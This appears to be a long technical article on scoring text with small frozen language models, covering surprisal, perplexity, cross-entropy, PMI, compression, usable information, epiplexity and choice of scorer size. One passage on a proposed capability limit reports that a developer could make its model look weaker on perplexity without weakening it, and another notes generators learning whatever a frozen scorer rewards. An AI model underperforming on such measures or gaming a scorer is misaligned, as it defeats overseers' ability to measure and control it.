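# Using small frozen language models to score the informativeness and surprise of text

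## What a language model's probability says about a text

A language model is a program that, given the beginning of a text, assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Most people use these models to write text, which they do by repeatedly drawing a next piece from those probabilities. The same probabilities can also be used to calculate how probable an existing text is under the model. Researchers use this number to filter training data, compare the output of AI systems, shorten prompts, rank answers and reward other models during training. They usually take it from a small model whose weights they keep fixed. A model in this role is a *scorer*, and the system whose text it scores, often far larger, is the *generator*.

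A number computed from a language model's probability for a text is sometimes close to a measure of how much a reader learns from the text, and sometimes reflects little more than how ordinary the wording is. Much depends on which of several related quantities one computes.

### From the next token to the whole text

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 50,257 tokens on its list. At each position, the model uses the tokens so far to compute one number for every token on the list. The softmax function exponentiates these numbers and divides each exponential by the sum of all of them. The results are positive and add up to 1, and the model uses them as its probabilities for the next token. Training adjusts the weights, the model's internal numbers, so that the tokens that came next in a very large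 body of text receive high probabilities.

The chain rule of probability turns these single steps into a probability for a whole text. If the text $x$ has tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and $q$ stands for the scorer's probabilities, then

$$q(x) = q(x_1)\, q(x_2 \mid x_1)\, q(x_3 \mid x_1, x_2) \cdots q(x_n \mid x_1, \dots, x_{n-1}).$$

The rule is exact, and because the softmax never gives a token a probability of zero, every string gets a positive probability, including strings the model could never have composed. For example, GPT-2 assigns a probability to each token of a sound proof in algebraic topology, even though it cannot write one.

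A language model assigns probability to a string of tokens, and only indirectly to what the string means. "The ferry is late" and "The ferry is behind schedule" give the same news, but the model divides its probability among these and all the other ways of wording it. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) treat the fact that many strings can express one idea as the key problem in evaluation. They add that the best automatic tools for recognising when two strings express the same idea are themselves language models. A low probability can therefore come from an unusual fact or from an unusual way of stating a common one, and the probability alone is not enough to distinguish them.

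### Surprisal and perplexity

Multiplying many small probabilities gives absurdly small numbers, so everyone works with logarithms. The *surprisal* of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability,

$$s(x_i) = -\log_2 q(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}),$$

in bits if the logarithm has base 2 and in nats if it is natural (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each further halving adds another. Because logarithms turn products into sums, the surprisal of a text is the sum over its tokens.

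In the table, the sentence "The ferry is late." has five tokens, counting the full stop, and the probabilities are invented. The last two columns give the probabilities when the sentence follows "Fog covered the harbour all morning."

| Token | Probability, sentence alone | Surprisal (bits) | Probability after the fog sentence | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1/8 | 3 | 1/4 | 2 |
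| ferry | 1/512 | 9 | 1/32 | 5 |
| is | 1/4 | 2 | 1/4 | 2 |
| late | 1/32 | 5 | 1/2 | 1 |
| . | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Whole sentence | 1/1,048,576 | 20 | 1/2,048 | 11 |

On its own, the sentence has a surprisal of 20 bits (about 13.9 nats), and nearly half of that comes from the word "ferry".

A longer text nearly always has a higher total, so comparisons between texts need some correction for length. *Perplexity* has one built in. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, a guide from the company that hosts many openly available models, defines it as the exponential of the average surprisal per token:

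$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = 2^{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i s(x_i)}.$$

If surprisal is measured in nats, the base is $e$ instead of 2 and the perplexity is the same. The ferry sentence averages 20/5 = 4 bits per token, so its perplexity is $2^4 = 16$, the same as for a choice among 16 equally likely tokens at each step. When the fog sentence comes first, the ferry sentence's average drops to 2.2 bits and its perplexity to about 4.6. Hugging Face notes that this definition suits models that predict from left to right but does not carry over well to models such as BERT, which fill in masked words using the text on both sides.

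Perplexity is never below 1, and it equals 1 when the scorer predicts a text with certainty. Figures below 1 that are reported as perplexity are logarithms of it. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives perplexity scores for OpenAI's models from about 0.99 down to under 0.8, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) correctly labels the measure log-perplexity.

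### Entropy and cross-entropy

Surprisal concerns the token that actually came. *Entropy* is the average surprisal over all the tokens that might have come, each weighted by its probability:

$$H(q) = -\sum_v q(v) \log_2 q(v).$$

Suppose that after "The ferry is" the scorer allows six continuations: "here" with probability 1/2, "full" with 1/4, "slow" with 1/8, "old" with 1/16, and "late" and "blue" with 1/32 each. The entropy at this position, which is the surprisal expected on average, is about 1.94 bits. "Late" has a surprisal of 5 bits, well above that average.

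That distribution may be a poor match for the world. On a foggy coast the true frequencies, $p$, might be 1/2 for "late", 1/4 for "here", 1/8 for "full", 1/16 for "slow" and 1/32 each for "old" and "blue". *Cross-entropy* is the average surprisal under the scorer when the tokens really come from $p$:

$$H(p, q) = -\sum_v p(v) \log_2 q(v).$$

Here it comes to about 3.47 bits. The entropy of $p$ itself is again 1.94 bits, because $p$ contains the same six probabilities in a different order. The remaining 1.53 bits are the price of using the wrong distribution. This gap, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative, so that always

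$$H(p, q) = H(p) + D(p \,\|\, q).$$

The true distribution of human language is unknown, but real text is a sample from it, so a model's average surprisal over a large sample estimates its cross-entropy per token. Raising 2 to the cross-entropy in bits gives the perplexity. A single sentence, such as the one about the ferry, gives only a very noisy estimate of either.

### Pointwise mutual information

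The fog sentence cut the surprisal of the ferry sentence from 20 bits to 11. That difference of 9 bits is the *pointwise mutual information*, or PMI, of the two sentences under this scorer:

$$\mathrm{pmi}(x; y) = \log_2 \frac{q(x \mid y)}{q(x)} = s(x) - s(x \mid y).$$

A PMI of nine bits means that the first sentence made the second $2^9 = 512$ times as likely. In the table, four of those bits come from "ferry", four from "late", one from "The", and none from "is" or the full stop. A first sentence about tax law might leave the second sentence's total at 20 bits, for a PMI of zero. A first sentence in another language could raise the total to 23 bits, for a PMI of −3.

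*Mutual information* is the average PMI over all pairs of texts from two sources, weighted by how often each pair occurs. It measures how much information the sources share. With the true probabilities, this average is never negative, even though the PMI of a single pair can be, and it is the same in both directions. A scorer's probabilities only approximate the true ones, so estimates between real texts may be negative or differ between directions.

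A rare word adds many bits to surprisal wherever it appears, but it adds to PMI only to the extent that the other text made it more likely.

### Why predicting is compressing

Surprisal can also be read as the length of a code. To send the ferry sentence in as few binary digits as possible to someone with an identical copy of the scorer, you would use a code that gives likely texts short codewords and unlikely texts long ones. Claude Shannon's source coding theorem of 1948 shows that no code the recipient can always decode has an average length below the entropy of the source. The ideal code length for a single text is its surprisal, the negative log of its probability.

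Arithmetic coding comes very close to this ideal. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) describe how it works with a language model in *Language Modeling Is Compression*. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among all possible first tokens, giving each a share equal to its probability. "The" gets a stretch 1/8 wide. The sender keeps that stretch, divides it in the same way among the possible second tokens, and keeps the part for "ferry", which is 1/512 of it. After five tokens, the remaining interval has a width equal to the probability of the sentence, $2^{-20}$. Any number inside it identifies the sentence, and such a number takes about 20 binary digits to write. The method adds roughly one bit in total, however long the message is. To decode, the recipient runs the same model, sees which token's stretch contains the number, and repeats. Both sides need exactly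 the same probabilities at every step, so the weights have to stay fixed.

If the scorer's distribution is wrong, the code still works but is longer on average, and that average length is the cross-entropy. Standard language model training minimises cross-entropy, so it trains the model to compress text. Conversely, any compressor implies a probability of 2^(−L) for a text it compresses to L bits, so even gzip, the common file-compression program, is a crude language model.

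Delétang and colleagues measured how much worse gzip compresses text than a language model does. They cut a billion bytes of English Wikipedia into pieces of 2,048 bytes and compressed each piece separately. Gzip reduced the data to 48.1% of its original size, while Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, or weights, reduced it to 8.9%. The short pieces put gzip at a disadvantage, but even on the undivided file it reached only 32.3%. Llama 2 had probably seen much of Wikipedia in training, which would have lowered its figure. These percentages also leave out the size of the model. With the weights included, Llama 2's output would be about 14 times as large as the original text. That makes it impractical for compressing a single gigabyte, but it hardly matters for scoring, which uses only the code length and doesn't require sending a file.

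In the same experiment, a model with 200,000 parameters, trained on the first tenth of the Wikipedia data, compressed the full set to 30.9% of its original size, well ahead of gzip. On patches of photographs, it produced codes almost twice as long as the raw data, while Llama 2 compressed them to 53.4%. A very small model can therefore be a good predictor of the kind of text it was trained on and useless elsewhere. Code length, like every other quantity defined here, depends on both the text and the scorer.

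### Why use a small, frozen scorer

In current practice, "small" models range from GPT-2, whose versions have about 0.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, to open models with about 8 billion. At two bytes per parameter, the largest GPT-2 takes up 3 gigabytes and an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16, so either fits on a single graphics card. "Frozen" means that the weights stay fixed while the scorer is in use.

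The most obvious advantage of this method is that it takes little compute. The scorer processes an existing text without generating anything, and one pass yields the probabilities of all the tokens in its window. Having a large model write a verdict on each text takes much more compute, which matters when there are a billion web pages to filter.

Computing PMI or perplexity requires access to the model's probabilities. According to Biderman and colleagues, many commercial interfaces to large models do not provide them, and running large evaluations through such interfaces is expensive, which mostly burdens independent researchers. The evaluation software they maintain can compute the probability of one text given another, compute the perplexity of a dataset, and generate text freely. Only generation works when the provider hides the probabilities.

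An open model with fixed weights also makes results repeatable, since anyone can download it and run the same calculation years later. Biderman and colleagues give a counterexample: the first Llama paper had to copy figures for Google's PaLM and Chinchilla from technical reports because those models were not available to run. Repeating a result also requires a record of the settings. In Hugging Face's worked example, GPT-2 Large has a perplexity of 19.44 on WikiText-2, a standard set of Wikipedia articles, when the text is cut into separate stretches of 1,024 tokens. The perplexity is 16.44 when the stretches overlap by half, which gives most tokens more context.

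The last reason to freeze the scorer is that a generator trained on its scores cannot raise its own score by changing the scorer. The generator can still learn to produce whatever the scorer rates highly, and any flaws in the scorer's ratings remain uncorrected. A frozen scorer also becomes outdated. GPT-2 was trained before the COVID-19 pandemic, so it still assigns the word "COVID" a low probability.

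### Two uses of the word perplexity

The literature uses the name perplexity for two uses of the same formula. The older use is to compare models on the same text, normally human writing that they have not seen. The entropy of the text is then the same for every model, so differences in cross-entropy reflect how well each one predicts, and lower is better. In this use, the 16.44 on WikiText-2 describes GPT-2 Large. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how capable their models may become, with perplexity in this sense as the shared measure, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Replying for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) gave three drawbacks of using the measure as a limit. One is that a developer could worsen its figure at almost no cost without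 weakening the model, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

The other use is to compare texts under a fixed scorer, where the score measures how predictable each text is to that scorer. One example is a system's *generative perplexity*, the perplexity of its samples under a separate frozen scorer. Here both terms of the cross-entropy can change at once. A generator can get a low perplexity because its output resembles the scorer's training data or because its output has very little variety, so a lower perplexity is not necessarily better. A page that repeats "The ferry is late." forty times will have a much lower perplexity than the sentence alone.

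## Deciding what to measure: why surprise is not the same as information

A reader learns little from a page of random tokens, which has very high perplexity, or from a page that repeats one sentence forty times, which has very low perplexity. A score that rewards either surprisal or predictability will therefore favour one of these pages, so finding informative text requires measuring something else as well.

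### The noise problem

Suppose a program picks every token at random from a list of 50,000, with equal chances. Each token then has a probability of 1/50,000 and a surprisal of

$$\log_2 50{,}000 \approx 15.6 \text{ bits}.$$

Someone who knows how the program works would have an average surprisal of 15.6 bits per token. A scorer trained on English has at least that much, because cross-entropy is never below entropy, and normally more, because its probabilities don't match the program's. By comparison, GPT-2 Large's perplexity of 16.44 on Wikipedia articles amounts to about 4 bits per token. A hundred random tokens therefore have a total surprisal of at least 1,560 bits on average, compared with about 400 for a hundred tokens of an encyclopedia.

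Boilerplate, by contrast, has very low surprise. If a scorer gives "reserved" a probability of 0.99 after "All rights", the word adds about 0.014 bits of surprise.

Shannon's theory measures how much choice the sender had, not what the message means, so none of this is a flaw in it. In *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver’s Introduction*, Weaver warned that a message full of meaning and a message of pure nonsense can contain exactly the same amount of information. If the only two possible messages are the King James Bible and the word "Yes", the choice between them amounts to one bit, however long the Bible is. Weaver also pointed out that noise on a line increases the information in the received signal, because it increases the uncertainty about what will arrive. Subtracting this spurious part leaves the useful information.

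Surprisal is a single total, so it can't be used on its own to work out what to subtract. One proposal is to measure how much the reader's beliefs change instead. Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi defined *Bayesian surprise* as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between an observer's beliefs after an observation and their beliefs before it. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* repeats their example of television static, where the exact pattern of pixels is extremely improbable but not necessarily relevant. *Novelty or Surprise?* illustrates the point with an observer who has two hypotheses. Data that are about equally improbable under both have high surprisal but leave the observer's beliefs almost unchanged.

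For example, suppose you think a ferry company is equally likely to be well run or badly run. Ten random tokens have a probability of about $2^{-156}$ either way, so they leave the odds even. The sentence "The ferry is late." might have a probability of $2^{-20}$ if the company is well run and $2^{-18}$ if it is badly run. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the company is badly run rises to 80%, a Bayesian surprise of about 0.28 bits. The sentence has far less surprisal than the random tokens, but only the sentence changes your beliefs. But someone has to write down the hypotheses first, because a language model does not come with a list of them.

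### Information that a limited reader can use

Mutual information handles random tokens correctly, since they share nothing with any other text, but it assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an opponent's encrypted messages that have been intercepted. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because unlimited computation would reveal the plans, but they are useless to anyone who cannot break the cipher.

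Xu and colleagues replace the ideal reader with a *predictive family*, written $\mathcal{V}$, which is the set of models that the reader is able to use. Each model $f$ in the family receives either a text $x$ or nothing at all, written $\varnothing$, and returns probabilities for whatever the reader wants to predict, $y$. The reader's uncertainty is the lowest average surprisal that any model in the family can reach, without the text and with it:

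$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](Y)\right], \qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\right].$$

*Predictive V-information* is the difference between them:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = \underbrace{H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)}_{\text{without the text}} - \underbrace{H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)}_{\text{with the text}}.$$

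If the family of readers contains every possible function, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information. With a smaller family, it is the *usable information*, the part that those readers can extract. The definition requires that a reader can always ignore the text and predict as if it were not there, which guarantees that V-information is never negative.

Let $Y$ be whether today's ferry is late or on time, with equal chances, and let $X$ be the harbour office's log, which is right on 31 days out of 32. Reading the log reduces your uncertainty about $Y$ from 1 bit to about 0.20 bits, so the log gives a model that reads English about 0.80 bits of usable information. If the office then encrypts the log with RSA, which has a public encryption key and a secret decryption key, the mutual information is still 0.80 bits, because unlimited computation would recover the text. For the same family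 of models, the usable information drops to about zero, and it returns to about 0.80 bits when the log is decrypted.

This could not happen with Shannon's measure. The *data-processing inequality* states that no function $t$ applied to a text can increase its mutual information with anything else, so $I(t(X);Y) \le I(X;Y)$. Some scoring methods rely on this inequality as a guarantee against manipulation. If $t$ is decryption, however, $I_{\mathcal{V}}(t(X) \to Y)$ is much greater than $I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y)$. Xu and colleagues describe this as computation creating usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) says more cautiously that processing adds no new information and only makes the existing information easier to use. The mathematics is the same under both descriptions, and it matches the everyday judgement that a worked solution can teach a student more than the bare theorem it follows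 from, even though an ideal mathematician could have derived every line.

V-information also depends on which variable is used to predict the other. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but factoring their product is believed to be very hard. The primes are therefore highly informative about the product, but a reader with limited computing power can learn little about the primes from the product.

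### From averages to single texts

V-information is an average over many pairs, and scoring needs a number for one text. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, supply one, *pointwise V-information* or PVI:

$$\mathrm{PVI}(x \to y) = -\log_2 g[\varnothing](y) + \log_2 g'[x](y).$$

Here $g$ is the model in the family that best predicts the label without the text, and $g'$ is the one that best predicts it with the text. In practice, one fine-tunes two copies of a pretrained model, $g$ on the labels paired with an empty string and $g'$ on the labels paired with the texts. The formula has the same form as PMI, and the average PVI over all pairs is the V-information, just as the average PMI is the mutual information.

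On a day when the harbour log is right, a well-trained $g'$ gives the true outcome a probability of 31/32, and the PVI is about 0.95 bits. On the one day in 32 when the log is wrong, the true outcome gets only 1/32, and the PVI is −4 bits, which means the reader would have predicted the outcome better without the log. The average over many days is again 0.80 bits.

Ethayarajh and colleagues used PVI to find difficult and mislabelled items in a dataset. On SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence in a pair follows from the other, items that the model BERT got right averaged 3.03 bits more PVI than items it got wrong. The same SNLI items were mostly hard for different models, with correlations above 0.80. On CoLA, where the task is to recognise grammatical sentences, the correlations were only between 0.40 and 0.65. So the amount of usable information in a text can depend a good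 deal on the model, even among models of similar size.

A PMI score from a frozen scorer resembles PVI but does not meet its definition, which calls for the best model in the family. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that neural models satisfy the definition's conditions if one fine-tunes all their parameters. A frozen scorer is a single model not tuned to the task, and it may be unable to ignore an unhelpful text. Its average PMI can therefore be negative, and a low value may mean either that the text is uninformative or that this scorer uses it poorly.

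### Epiplexity: what there is to learn

V-information requires a target $Y$ that the text helps to predict, but often there isn't one. For example, someone filtering web pages for training data wants to know whether the pages contain anything worth learning, without having a particular task in mind. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines a quantity for this case.

Imagine sending someone a dataset $X$ in two parts. The first part is a program $P$ that assigns probabilities to data of this kind, and the second is the data, encoded with those probabilities. The program has to run within a time limit $T$. Choose the program that makes the whole message shortest:

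$$P^\star = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T} \left\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P(X)}\right] \right\},$$

where $|P|$ is the program's length in bits and $\mathcal{P}_T$ is the set of programs that are fast enough. *Epiplexity* is the length of the winning program, and *time-bounded entropy* is the expected length of the encoded data:

$$S_T(X) = |P^\star|, \qquad H_T(X) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P^\star(X)}\right].$$

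For random bits, the best program is a very short one that treats all strings as equally likely. Nearly the whole message is encoded data, so the entropy is maximal and the epiplexity is close to zero. For a string such as 01010101…, a very short program predicts everything, so both quantities are close to zero. Epiplexity is high only for data with patterns that take a long program to describe. It is therefore low for both the random page and the repetitive page, as it should be, which is impossible for a score that only rises or only falls with surprisal.

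Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The simpler of their two methods records the surprisal of each batch of data just before the network trains on it, then subtracts the surprisal of the same batch under the finished network. The sum of these differences over the training run is the area between the loss curve and its final level. On random tokens, a new network starts at about 15.6 bits per token and stays there, so the area is zero. On a repeated sentence, the loss drops almost at once, so the area is small. On ordinary prose, the loss keeps falling for billions of tokens, so the area is larger. This method rests on a heuristic argument, and its estimates are usually several times larger than those from their more rigorous method, which takes 2 to 10 times as long. The two methods rank datasets similarly.

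Finzi and colleagues tested epiplexity on elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells, each on or off, where a fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its own state and its two neighbours'. They trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Rule 15 produces a simple periodic pattern, and the models learned it quickly. Rule 30 produces what looks like noise, and the models made no progress on it. On rule 54 the loss kept falling slowly, and epiplexity was high. All three rules fit in a table with eight entries, so the length of the generating program would not have distinguished them. Among natural data, web text had more epiplexity than the same number of tokens of chess games or small images. The images had the most total information, but over 99% of it was random.

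A model can learn a lot from data with high epiplexity, but what it learns may or may not help with a particular task. The evidence that it helps is encouraging but thin. In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) trained one model on each of five kinds of text. They found a correlation of 0.88 between epiplexity and average accuracy on seven tasks, though with five data points this is only borderline significant. When they chose training data by predicted epiplexity, a model with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 43.3% on ten tasks, compared with 42.2% without selection and 42.8% with the best earlier method.

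Epiplexity is not yet practical for judging a single text. It describes a dataset and a learner, and estimating it requires measuring how the learner improves during training, but a frozen scorer does not improve. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither estimation method naturally yields a signal that takes little compute, even for one batch of training data. Su and colleagues get around this by using the current loss in place of the final loss, but they still have to train a model.

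### What looks like noise to a weak scorer

V-information and epiplexity both make information depend on the reader, and a small scorer is a weak reader that can mistake structured data for random data. For example, a cryptographically secure pseudorandom generator might stretch a secret 256-bit seed into a million bits. The Shannon entropy of the output is at most 256 bits, because the seed determines all of it. But Finzi and colleagues prove that if such generators exist, as cryptographers believe, any observer whose running time grows only polynomially will find nearly maximal time-bounded entropy in the output and almost no epiplexity, because it cannot tell the output from coin flips without the seed.

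Text in cipher works the same way, and a scorer will meet milder cases much more often. Ethayarajh and colleagues mention that translation into a language with a very complex grammar would make the same content less usable to the same model. An English reader's scorer may give a plain news report in Thai a surprisal that would indicate gibberish in English. The tiny model trained on Wikipedia likewise scored photographs as if they were noise, though Llama 2 did not.

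With a mathematical proof the problem is less obvious, because most of the wording is ordinary. Suppose the argument depends on setting a constant to 41. A scorer that cannot follow the reasoning might spread its probability evenly over the 90 two-digit numbers, giving "41" and any wrong two-digit number the same surprisal of 6.5 bits. PMI with the question doesn't help, because the question makes mathematical vocabulary more likely but gives this scorer no way to work out the constant. A reference that also uses 41 does help, because recognising a repeated number is far easier than deriving it.

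Mistakes also raise surprisal. In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025), ungrammatical sentences and grammatical sentences with an odd meaning raised surprisal by similar amounts in most of the models tested. A new discovery, a typing error and a foreign phrase can therefore all get the same score.

### Likelihood and truth

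In the previous section's example, the scorer gave "here" a probability of 1/2 after "The ferry is", and "late" a probability of 1/32. If the ferry is actually late, the false sentence is still sixteen times as probable as the true one. The scorer has no information about the ferry itself. Its probabilities reflect what people tend to write, and people write plausible falsehoods more often than surprising facts.

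A language model used as a scorer can give an impossible sentence a higher probability than one that is merely unlikely. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* with pairs of sentences that differ in one word. In one pair, an explorer gives a car a parking ticket, which is unlikely, and in the other sentence a brake does, which is impossible. They compared the probabilities that 35 models gave to the sentences in 154 such English pairs. The models did well when the possible sentence was also typical. In the hardest condition, where the impossible word fit the topic and the possible word didn't, every model gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time. Larger models did no better, and in one family ranging from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, accuracy on these pairs never rose above chance at any stage of training.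 The sentences test only one kind of impossibility, lifeless things doing what only living things can do, but the result fits the explanation that the models rely on whether words belong together.

Likelihood is still somewhat related to truth. One reason may be that false statements cluster. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) reports that in a set of annotated news articles, two statements from the same article were both certainly false about twice as often as expected by chance. A model that detects one false statement can therefore predict the rest of the text slightly better by assigning higher probability to other false statements.

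*Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) tested how well perplexity separates true statements from false ones, using short statements in eight languages and models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In English, a random true statement had lower perplexity than a random false one about 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 56% in Hindi and averaged 64% over all eight languages. A second method compared two probabilities for the same statement, one after a prompt describing factual statements and one after a prompt describing non-factual ones. Rare words and other irrelevant features that make a statement improbable affect both probabilities, so much of their effect cancels out. This raised the English figure to 78% and the average to 69%. That is accurate enough to help rank many claims but much too unreliable for deciding whether a particular claim is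 true, and the test covered only single, simple facts.

PMI between two texts has the same limitation, because it measures whether they agree, not whether they are true. Two reports that the ferry sank make each other more probable, even if it didn't sink. The harbour log's error lowered its score by 4 bits only because $Y$ was the ferry's actual arrival. If $Y$ had been a newspaper story copied from the log, the error would have raised the score. Basing a measure on meaning doesn't guarantee truth either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* identifies Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap's theory as the first detailed theory of semantic information. Their theory measures a statement's content by how many possibilities it excludes. A contradiction excludes all of them, so "A triangle has four sides" has more content than any true statement about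 the world.

### Five texts under three scores

Suppose a hard question in number theory gets five replies. The first is a polite stock paragraph that would fit any question. The second is a string of random tokens. The third repeats one true and relevant sentence forty times. The fourth is a correct proof that is too advanced for the scoring model, and the fifth is a fluent, textbook-style argument for a false answer. The proof should rank first and the repeated sentence second, because it contains one sentence of relevant content. The other three contain nothing useful, and the false argument could do harm.

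The table gives the ranks expected from the definitions, with 1 as the best. Perplexity and surprisal are both averages per token, so one column is the reverse of the other. PMI is the total for each reply given the question. The forty copies have little more PMI than a single copy, because after the first one the scorer can predict the rest without the question. The false argument here is accidental, but people can also construct nonsense with low perplexity on purpose.

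| Reply | Rank by low perplexity | Rank by high surprisal | Rank by PMI | Which rankings are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boilerplate | 2 | 4 | 4–5 | Low perplexity: an empty text beats the proof |
| Random tokens | 5 | 1 | 4–5 | High surprisal: noise comes first |
| Repeated sentence | 1 | 5 | 3 | Low perplexity: it beats the proof. High surprisal: it loses to noise |
| Correct proof beyond the scorer | 4 | 2 | 1–2 | Low perplexity: only noise ranks lower. High surprisal: it loses to noise. PMI: it may only tie with the false argument |
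| Fluent falsehood | 3 | 3 | 1–2 | All three: it beats the proof on perplexity, beats the true sentence on surprisal and may tie with the proof on PMI |

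## Choosing and setting up the scorer

In the comparison of five replies, the correct proof scored only as well as a fluent falsehood because the scorer was too weak to follow the proof. A larger scorer is the obvious remedy, but a small one does just as well for some purposes and better for a few. Other choices, such as the tokenizer, the prompt and the treatment of length, also affect the score.

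### Size

The most direct evidence on scorer size comes from *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024), which scored peer reviews that a range of language models wrote for machine learning conference submissions. Each review's score was based on how much it raised the probability that the scorer assigned to a human review of the same submission. The 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, each used as the scorer, ranked the reviewing systems in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.93 (1 would mean identical orders). In two variants where the scorer also received a summary of the submission, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.90. The small scorer runs on a single L4, a modest data-centre graphics card, while the large one ran on two much more powerful H100s.

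These correlations are between averages over many papers, where errors on single reviews tend to cancel out, so they don't show that the small scorer would agree with the large one about two particular reviews. GPT-4o had also rewritten all the reviews in a uniform style beforehand, so the results depended partly on a much larger model. Even a good scorer doesn't help if it is used to compute the wrong quantity. On a set of student reviews graded by an instructor, the probability that the 8-billion-parameter scorer assigned to the review itself had a correlation of −0.51 with the grades, while the two main scores based on mutual information had correlations of 0.43 and 0.48.

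Research on reading gives a reason to prefer small scorers. People read surprising words more slowly, and psycholinguists use a model's surprisal to predict the slowdown. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, compared 17 models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families, with 124 million to 66 billion parameters. They used the reading times of 181 people who read ten stories word by word, and the eye movements of ten people who read 67 newspaper editorials. They measured how much each model's surprisal improved predictions of reading times based on simpler features such as word length.

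In every family, the smallest model improved the prediction of reading times most, and the improvement shrank as models got larger. The larger models' surprisal was too low on nouns and adjectives, especially names. For example, a large model gives "Presley" very low surprisal after "Elvis", but people still take extra time to read names. On the groups of words with the worst errors, the largest model in a family typically gave about 2 bits less surprisal than the smallest.

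Later studies mostly confirm the pattern but disagree about its cause. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) concludes that it is not caused by test passages leaking into the training data. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) extends it to brain scans. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) proposes that reading speed depends mainly on how common a word is, alone or after the previous word or two. Across three model families and two eye-tracking datasets, the models whose predictions were closest to these simple frequencies also fitted reading times best. The Pythia models fitted best after about 2 billion of their 300 billion training tokens.

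Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, trace large models' poor fit to human data to using only the last layer. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers can also convert an earlier layer's output into next-word probabilities. With the best layer, large models fitted human data as well as small ones or better. Early layers suited fast responses such as eye movements, and later layers suited slower ones. Ordinary scoring software uses the last layer, so in practice a small model is still the simpler way to estimate an ordinary reader's surprise. However, reading time measures effort, so these results don't show whether a small model can distinguish a sound proof from an unsound one.

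Small models have also done well at detecting machine-written text. In *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues (2023) tested 23 models as detectors of text from 15 generators. They made many copies of each text, replacing a few words at random in each copy, and compared the detector's log-probability for the original with its average for the copies. These changes tend to lower the probability of machine text more than that of human text.

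The reported metric, AUC, is the chance that a random machine-written text gets a higher score than a random human-written one, so 0.5 is guessing. In detecting ChatGPT text, OPT with 125 million parameters reached 0.81, and OPT with 6.7 billion reached 0.58. Partly trained models also beat fully trained ones. The larger detectors also gave high probability to human writing, and relatively low probability to text from generators smaller than themselves, so the difference that detection relies on shrank or vanished.

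That advantage may be specific to the method. *RepreGuard* (2025) detects machine text from a model's internal activations, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters performed best, with an AUC of 0.947. Phi-2, with 2.7 billion, followed at 0.941 and beat most of the 7-billion-parameter models. Researchers still use very small scorers on the output of much larger systems. For example, *Beyond Raw Detection Scores* (2026) uses GPT-2 to score text from ChatGPT and Claude. A sensible approach to a new task is to score a sample with two sizes of model and use the smaller one if the rankings agree.

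### Training data and kinship with the generator

A scorer's surprisal depends on its training data. At similar model sizes, the OPT models, trained on about 180 billion tokens, fitted reading times better than the GPT-2 models, trained on about 15 billion. GPT-Neo, trained on about 247 billion, did no better than OPT, so more data helps only up to a point. The kind of text also matters. When Michaelov and Levy predicted reading times from plain word counts, counts from C4, a broad collection of web pages, did better than expected for a collection of its size. They suggest that C4 may be closer to everyday language than collections selected for quality.

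Many open models come in a base version and an instruction-tuned version, which is trained further to answer requests. The two give different probabilities, and neither is always the better scorer. In *RepreGuard*, the tuned versions usually detected machine text better, but the base version of Llama 3.1 did better than its tuned version.

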